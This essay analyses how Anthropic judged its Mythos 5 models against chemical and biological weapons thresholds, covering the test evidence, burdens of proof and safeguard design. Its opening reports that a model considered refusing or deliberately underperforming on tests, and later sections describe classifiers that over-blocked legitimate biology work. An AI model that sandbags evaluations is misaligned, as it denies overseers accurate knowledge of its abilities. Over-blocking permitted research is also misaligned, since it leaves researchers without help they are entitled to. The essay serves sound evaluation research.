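Models may also perform below their ability in tests. For many of its weapons tests, Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version, which has not had the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Even this version of Mythos 5 considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the biology tasks, although Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Researchers have also shown that AI models can underperform on purpose in test settings. Testers therefore can't assume that a model that appears to cooperate is doing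 its best, though this research isn't evidence that any model has hidden an ability to help with weapons.

### Two thresholds and two burdens of proof

Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain and then use a known weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon of that kind.

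Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached the CB-1 threshold without finding that it had. The company wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold, and that it would classify Mythos 5 as CB-1 by default "without compelling evidence to the contrary". It concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

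The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might have reached CB-2 came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the other three biologists' teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

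If specialist knowledge made no difference, two non-specialist teams would take the top two places one time in five. If it made a small difference, that result would be only slightly less likely. The exercise therefore can't show whether Mythos 5 removed the specialists' advantage or only reduced it. The exercise also had no group working without AI, so nobody knows how large the specialists' advantage on this task would have been without it.

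Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold mainly because the model rarely produced new ideas and its judgement was poor. Most of its proposals recombined published work. It tended to accept whatever plan the user proposed, and sometimes carried out a plan after identifying a flaw in it. These weaknesses are relevant because a team would want a leading specialist largely for ideas and judgement. Mythos 5 also made arithmetic mistakes, but these are less relevant because a well-funded team could employ somebody to check the sums.

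Anthropic's list also includes the company's inability to test whether the model's biological designs would work, which it said made the other two limitations worse. This is a different kind of reason, because an untested design may work or fail. The lack of a test is a reason for uncertainty, and it supports a conclusion of "not crossed" only if the burden of proof is on those who think the model has crossed the threshold.

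In the same document, Anthropic presumed that the model had reached CB-1 unless strong evidence showed otherwise, but required positive evidence to conclude that it had reached CB-2. Anthropic had a practical reason to spend less effort on CB-1, because the safeguards for it were already in place. It added safeguards for CB-2 without waiting for the model to reach that threshold. The public version, Claude Fable 5, has classifiers that send most advanced biology questions to a weaker model, and only vetted users can use Mythos 5, a version with fewer restrictions.

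This reduced the risk from ordinary users more than the risk from governments. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 security, and thought a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of getting access to the unrestricted model, for example by stealing it. It didn't think states were prioritizing such attempts. Overall, it judged the risk of a catastrophe from new weapons to be low, but higher than for any earlier model.

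### The decisions after June

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, from September, reaches the same conclusions about both thresholds. Anthropic wrote in the opening summary that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but the detailed account is again more cautious. There, Anthropic reasoned that Mythos 5.1 was generally more capable than models it had already treated as CB-1. Anthropic had first treated a model as CB-1 as a precaution, because it was in doubt, and then carried that precaution over from one model to the next. Someone who reads only the summary could easily mistake it for a finding.

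| Evidence | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (experts: 22%) | 56%, or 59% with the new software | 58% with the new software |
| Two long virology tasks (0.80 is notable) | 0.77 and 0.91 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Crop disease exercise | Two of three non-specialist teams beat every specialist team | Specialist teams slightly ahead |
| CB-1 | Treated as reached | Treated as reached |
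| CB-2 | Not reached, but near the border | Not reached, with some uncertainty |

The new exercise had five teams, two of them with specialists. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. The specialists still caught technical problems that the model had missed.

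Anthropic found that the model had the same weaknesses as Mythos 5 and two others. It sometimes misreported the conclusions of published papers, and its laboratory plans sometimes ignored limits the user had set, such as the available space or staff. An expert can catch these mistakes, but a novice may carry them into later work. The model is therefore more useful to experts, and its mistakes are stronger evidence that it would not help novices than that it would not help a well-funded team.

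Outside reviewers who read the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but criticised how Anthropic had reached that conclusion. The conclusion depended heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten people. Three chemistry experts rated how much the model helped on a scale from 0 to 4. Two gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. The average is 2, which no expert gave, and the median is 3, which does not reflect the third expert's rating. The third expert may have noticed faults that the others missed, or may have been worse at getting useful answers from the model.

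The reviewers also suspected under-elicitation in a test of designing genetic sequences. Human participants could spend up to three hours on it, and people with their skills earn roughly $150 to $250 an hour. The model had two hours and a million tokens (the units of text it reads and writes), which cost about $50. A fair test doesn't require equal spending, but Anthropic's results suggest that the limit mattered. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a day, twice as many tokens and eight reports from earlier attempts, the model improved on every measure. Anthropic didn't test the reports separately, so they may have helped more than the extra time.

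A larger budget might not have changed the decision, though. Mythos 5.1 already matched leading human candidates in the ordinary version of the test, and Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed the CB-2 threshold because its ideas and judgement were weak. Anthropic reported that better prompting and tools reduced some of these faults, but that the model still lacked new ideas even with persistent effort.

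A more serious problem is that the version the experts tested may have been weaker than the finished model. Anthropic used a helpful-only version for this work, and suspects that the faults are more pronounced in it. Anthropic saw similar faults in the finished model and kept its conclusion, but said that the difference modestly lowered its confidence. If a company concludes that a model has not crossed a threshold because it performed badly in tests, the tested version has to perform at least as well as the one an attacker might steal.

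Nobody outside the company published an independent assessment of the CB-2 decision based on the unpublished evidence. Outside organisations had helped to run some of the tests, but that is different from trying to refute the conclusion. Physicists' safety reports on particle colliders also lacked an independent attempt at refutation. Kent proposed appointing a second team to look for the flaw, which would work here too. The reviewers could see the dangerous details in private and publish only their verdict.

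Anthropic made the same decision twice more that autumn. Three weeks after Mythos 5.1, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated that model as CB-1 but not CB-2, because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its faults. Mythos 5.2 followed in November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public version, Fable 5.2, also has strong biology safeguards, and biomedical researchers can apply for access to Mythos.

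Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on new AI models, agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) he asked what result would have changed the decision. According to the account he quotes, experts and non-experts again worked in teams for 16 hours, this time on new scenarios. No plan scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which is fairly strong evidence against CB-2. Yet most participants said that they could not have finished in the time available without the model. Mowshowitz doubted that judging a series of small improvements after the fact would give warning before a model became dangerous.

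The estimates of time saved illustrate his point. Graders thought that reproducing the plans made with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days without it, compared with 72.5 days for those made with Mythos 5. The tasks were different, so the two figures don't show that the newer model saved less time, and neither can be used to judge how close a model is to the threshold.

### A lopsided burden

The definition of CB-2 makes it much easier to conclude that a model has not crossed the threshold than that it has. Showing that a model has crossed it requires evidence that the model could replace scarce experts all the way from designing an agent to using it, and no company can ethically run the experiment that would produce this evidence. A company can conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold if it finds one important part of the work that the model does badly or that nobody has been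 able to test.

Suppose that developing a weapon takes ten kinds of expert work, that a model can do all ten, and that a company tests each separately. If each test independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly reporting that the model can't do the work, the model will fail at least one test about 65 per cent of the time. A company that treats any failure as proof that the model can't help develop the weapon would therefore clear a dangerous model about two times in three, even if it acted in good faith.

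A company could reply that the work requires every step, so the project fails if there is a step that neither the model nor the team can do. Mueller reasoned the same way about terrorists, and both arguments assume that the team will remain unable to do that step. A team that CB-2 describes as well resourced may already have somebody who can do it. A model's weakness should count as evidence that it hasn't crossed CB-2 only if the weakness concerns expertise that the team would otherwise have to recruit, and only if the tests were likely to find that ability in a model that had it.

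Definitions can also change between models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an updated threshold for new chemical and biological weapons among the changes to the company's policy. Anthropic also made a smaller change to a test of whether a model can design DNA that gets past DNA sellers' screening. In June, a model would have caused high concern by defeating every screening method for at least one of ten pathogens, but in September it had to meet every criterion for all ten, with every method. The change to the test probably didn't affect the decision, since Anthropic doubts that the test predicts real success and plans to drop it. Still, a company that decides after a test what result is good enough is in much the same position as the CIA when it chose between its two dates for the Soviet bomb.

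### Warning levels and the cost of false alarms

One proposed remedy is to keep CB-1 and CB-2 but add warning levels between them. Each level would specify in advance a result that a company can measure, such as how long teams take to finish a task with the model or how often an expert has to correct the model. Once a level was reached, the company would have to apply particular safeguards or justify not applying them, so partial evidence would count in favour of caution. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds already did something like this in 2025.

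If the trigger for adding safeguards had been non-specialist teams beating specialist ones, Mythos 5 would have met it in June and Mythos 5.1 would not have met it in September, though Anthropic considers 5.1 the more capable model. If the trigger had been 0.80 on the virology task on which Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers, two earlier models would have met it, Mythos 5 would not have, and Mythos 5.1 would have. A company that followed these triggers exactly would have added and removed safeguards largely because of chance and writing style.

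A company could avoid this by keeping a safeguard, once triggered, until there is positive evidence that it is unnecessary. But false alarms would then accumulate. If each of ten triggers has a 5 per cent chance of going off for a harmless model, at least one will go off for 40 per cent of harmless models.

Counting test results together works better than letting any single result decide. Suppose a warning goes off when a model passes at least seven of the tests for the ten kinds of work. A model that can do all ten will trigger it about 99 per cent of the time, while one that can do only five will trigger it about 1 per cent of the time if each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing it. These figures assume that errors are independent, but a model that quietly underperforms or a faulty testing program could spoil several results at once, so some of the tests should use different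 methods and different testers.

False alarms have already hindered biologists. To launch Fable 5 sooner, Anthropic prioritized classifiers that would miss little and put off making them more precise. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company was blocking almost all questions about biology at launch. People who asked about symptoms or laboratory results got an answer from a weaker model instead, and some users' work stopped halfway through.

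Harmful questions are hard to separate from useful ones because medicine and weapons often require the same knowledge. Making a live vaccine means growing the organism that causes the disease, and a common drug for high blood pressure came from research on snake venom. Attackers are also extremely rare. If one session in a million is malicious and the safeguards trigger in 5 per cent of harmless ones, they will interrupt about 50,000 harmless sessions for each malicious session.

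In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules for its classifiers and cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85 per cent. Everyday medical and educational questions now get through more often, but sensitive work in fields such as virology and toxicology remains restricted.

More precise safeguards are worth having at a lower probability of danger. Suppose that blocking biology questions costs $1 billion in lost research and, if the model is dangerous, averts a tenth of a $100 billion loss. The blocks are then worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 10 per cent. If more precise rules cut the cost by 85 per cent, that threshold falls to 1.5 per cent, or to about 1.9 per cent if those rules avert only 8 per cent of the loss. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that warning levels would be most useful if each one triggered the cheapest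 safeguard that addresses the specific ability the company has found, since a level that blocked all of biology would need much stronger evidence.

Warning levels also require judgement, because somebody has to choose the tests and decide how many passes are enough. Their advantage is that these decisions come before the results, when nobody knows which ones would delay a release.

### The sceptical case of 2024

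The sceptical review by Aidan Peppin, Sara Hooker and colleagues appeared in December 2024, five months before Anthropic activated ASL-3. The researchers examined whether language models might increase biological risk by giving people information and helping them plan, and whether specialised biological tools might do so by helping people design something new. They thought the research on both used weak methods, and saw no immediate risk from the models and tools of the time.

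That conclusion was about the AI of 2024, so later models can't prove it wrong, but it is now out of date, as can happen to any claim that nobody can do something yet. Since then, novices with AI have done far better than those without it at written and computer tasks, and Anthropic has reported that its tests showed Fable 5 could give a would-be weapon maker "significant uplift". Results in real laboratories are still much weaker.

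The distinction between general chatbots and specialised biological tools has also become less clear. Anthropic asked its general models to predict which altered versions of a harmless virus's shell would assemble properly. Every model it tested from Claude Sonnet 4.6 onwards did better than a simple use of a specialised protein model. Reviewing chatbots and biological tools separately could now miss what a chatbot can do with a biologist's data and software.

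The reviewers' complaint about methods has held up better than their conclusion. In February 2026 Anthropic said that the science of testing models still couldn't give decisive answers. The lack of good studies made it hard to show in 2024 that AI was dangerous, and now that companies treat their best models as able to help with known weapons, it makes it hard to show that those models are safe.
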